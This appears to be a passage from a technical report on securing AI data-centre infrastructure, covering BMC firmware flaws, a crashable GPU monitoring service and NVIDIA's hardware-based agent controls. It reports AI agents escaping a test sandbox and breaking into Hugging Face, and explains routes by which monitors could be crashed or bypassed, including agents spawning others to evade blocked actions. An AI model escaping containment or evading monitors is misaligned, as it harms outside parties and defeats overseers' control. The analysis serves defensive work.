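The count of 51,000 is good evidence of how many devices respond to strangers, but it doesn't show how many are in AI servers. At least some are, because Moore found devices that had no login password and were attached to a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware. The internal figures come from runZero's customers, who may not be typical. They may be more careful than other companies, or they may have hired runZero because their networks were in poor order. runZero also sells tools for finding exposed devices, although it released the scanner from this study for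 free.

One of the flaws is in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that several manufacturers use, including NVIDIA for its BlueField DPUs. It lets an attacker log in as any user. NVIDIA's guide for deploying Argus requires the same administrator password on the BMC of every DPU that its management software controls, while Network World recommends a different password for each device. Someone who learned the shared password and could reach the management network might take over every DPU-based monitor on the platform. The operator should therefore guard that network at least as closely as the servers.

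An agent might be able to reach the BMC from the server itself instead of over the network. Many servers have an internal channel that lets the host's operating system send commands to the BMC without a separate password. Moore advises turning this channel off where nobody needs it, because it gives anyone with root on the host a direct path to the BMC.

Moore's study covers many devices in little depth. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* examines in depth a single BMC firmware package that many data centres use, and reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The firmware lacked several protections against memory attacks that have been standard on ordinary computers for years. NVIDIA's security researchers worked with the firmware's developer, American Megatrends, which fixed the problems.

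They then used the BMC's remote console to change the server's boot settings and get into its operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but they confirmed that they could also turn it off by writing to the server's firmware memory from the BMC. An attacker who can do that controls what the server loads before any write lock takes effect. A key server that checks attestations should still detect this, because the changed settings and software would normally produce different measurements.

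Both studies support keeping BMCs on a separate network, installing updates quickly and never exposing BMCs to the internet. These steps cost far less than a new monitor, which may not be worth much without them.

### A monitor that strangers could crash

DCGM Exporter is NVIDIA software that reports data about a server's GPUs, such as memory use, power use and errors. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers whose reports anyone on the internet could read. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* puts the number of organisations at about 300 and the hardware's value at around $100 million.

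Lava also found a flaw that let a stranger crash the software by overloading it, and possibly slow down the AI programs on the same server. According to Cybernews, thousands of servers were exposed but only hundreds were at risk from this flaw, so the 2,000 figure is higher than the number an attacker could have crashed. NVIDIA confirmed the problem, which was rated high severity, and released a fix.

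DCGM Exporter is one place where an operator might see the rise in memory errors that a Rowhammer attack can cause, although it isn't an integrity monitor. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash it before starting to hammer, and only an operator who treated missing data as an alarm would have noticed. The reports describe no attack that used the flaw.

An attacker could crash this software over a network connection, without access to the server's kernel. Write-locking the software's code or verifying its hash would not have stopped the attack. Putting the service behind a login and a firewall would have prevented it at almost no cost.

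### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and related software. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the activity to May and June, while *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (The Straits Times) places the incident in July. July may be when the public learned of it.

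NVIDIA used the incident to argue for its platform. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, told reporters that "this new security platform could have stopped the breach". According to CNA's *Nvidia releases AI safety software*, he based this on what NVIDIA knew, and AI companies would have needed to use the platform for testing their models early on. NVIDIA has a financial interest in the claim, since it sells the hardware and had agreed earlier in September to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

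The claim is reasonable as far as the mechanism goes. If all of an agent's traffic has to pass through a device that the agent can't control, and the device blocks every destination the test doesn't need, then escaping from the software sandbox isn't enough to reach another company. But someone has to decide what the test needs, and Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the companies deploying the agents have to write the rules themselves. Earlence Fernandes, a computer security researcher, says that writing the right policy remains hard.

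Many AI tests need to download models or data from Hugging Face, so a policy might well list it as an approved destination. A rule that checked only the address would let through an attack on the site itself. A better rule would allow downloads of specified files and refuse everything else. Alternatively, a trusted machine could fetch the files beforehand so that the agent needs no connection. Both options require someone to know in advance what the agent will need.

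Help Net Security reports that NVIDIA lists blocked actions among the things that can lead an agent to stray from its task. A very strict policy could therefore give agents more reasons to look for a way around it. NVIDIA says its tools can detect some workarounds, such as an agent starting several others to do what it isn't allowed to do itself.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that capable agents can escape a software sandbox and harm someone outside it, which is a reason to put some controls on separate hardware. It is much weaker evidence for any particular product. The attackers faced the defences in place at the time and might have behaved differently if those had included a DPU. NVIDIA also announced its platform after the incident, when its engineers could already consider how it would have handled the attackers' route.

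OpenAI and NVIDIA could test the claim by running the same models on the same exercise with the platform installed. Even then, one success would say little. If a protection stops all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a platform blocks the only attack attempted, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 95%. The bound falls to 26% after ten blocked attacks in a row and to 5% after 59. The agents should be free to try new routes, because repeating one attack 59 times tests only the defence against that attack. The testers should also record how often the platform blocks legitimate work, since a policy that blocked every task would pass the attack tests.

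Hardware integrity protections may have had little to do with this case. The reports describe an escape and a break-in, not an altered filter. A write lock and a timed hash could both have worked as designed while the agents got out through a connection that nobody had thought to close.
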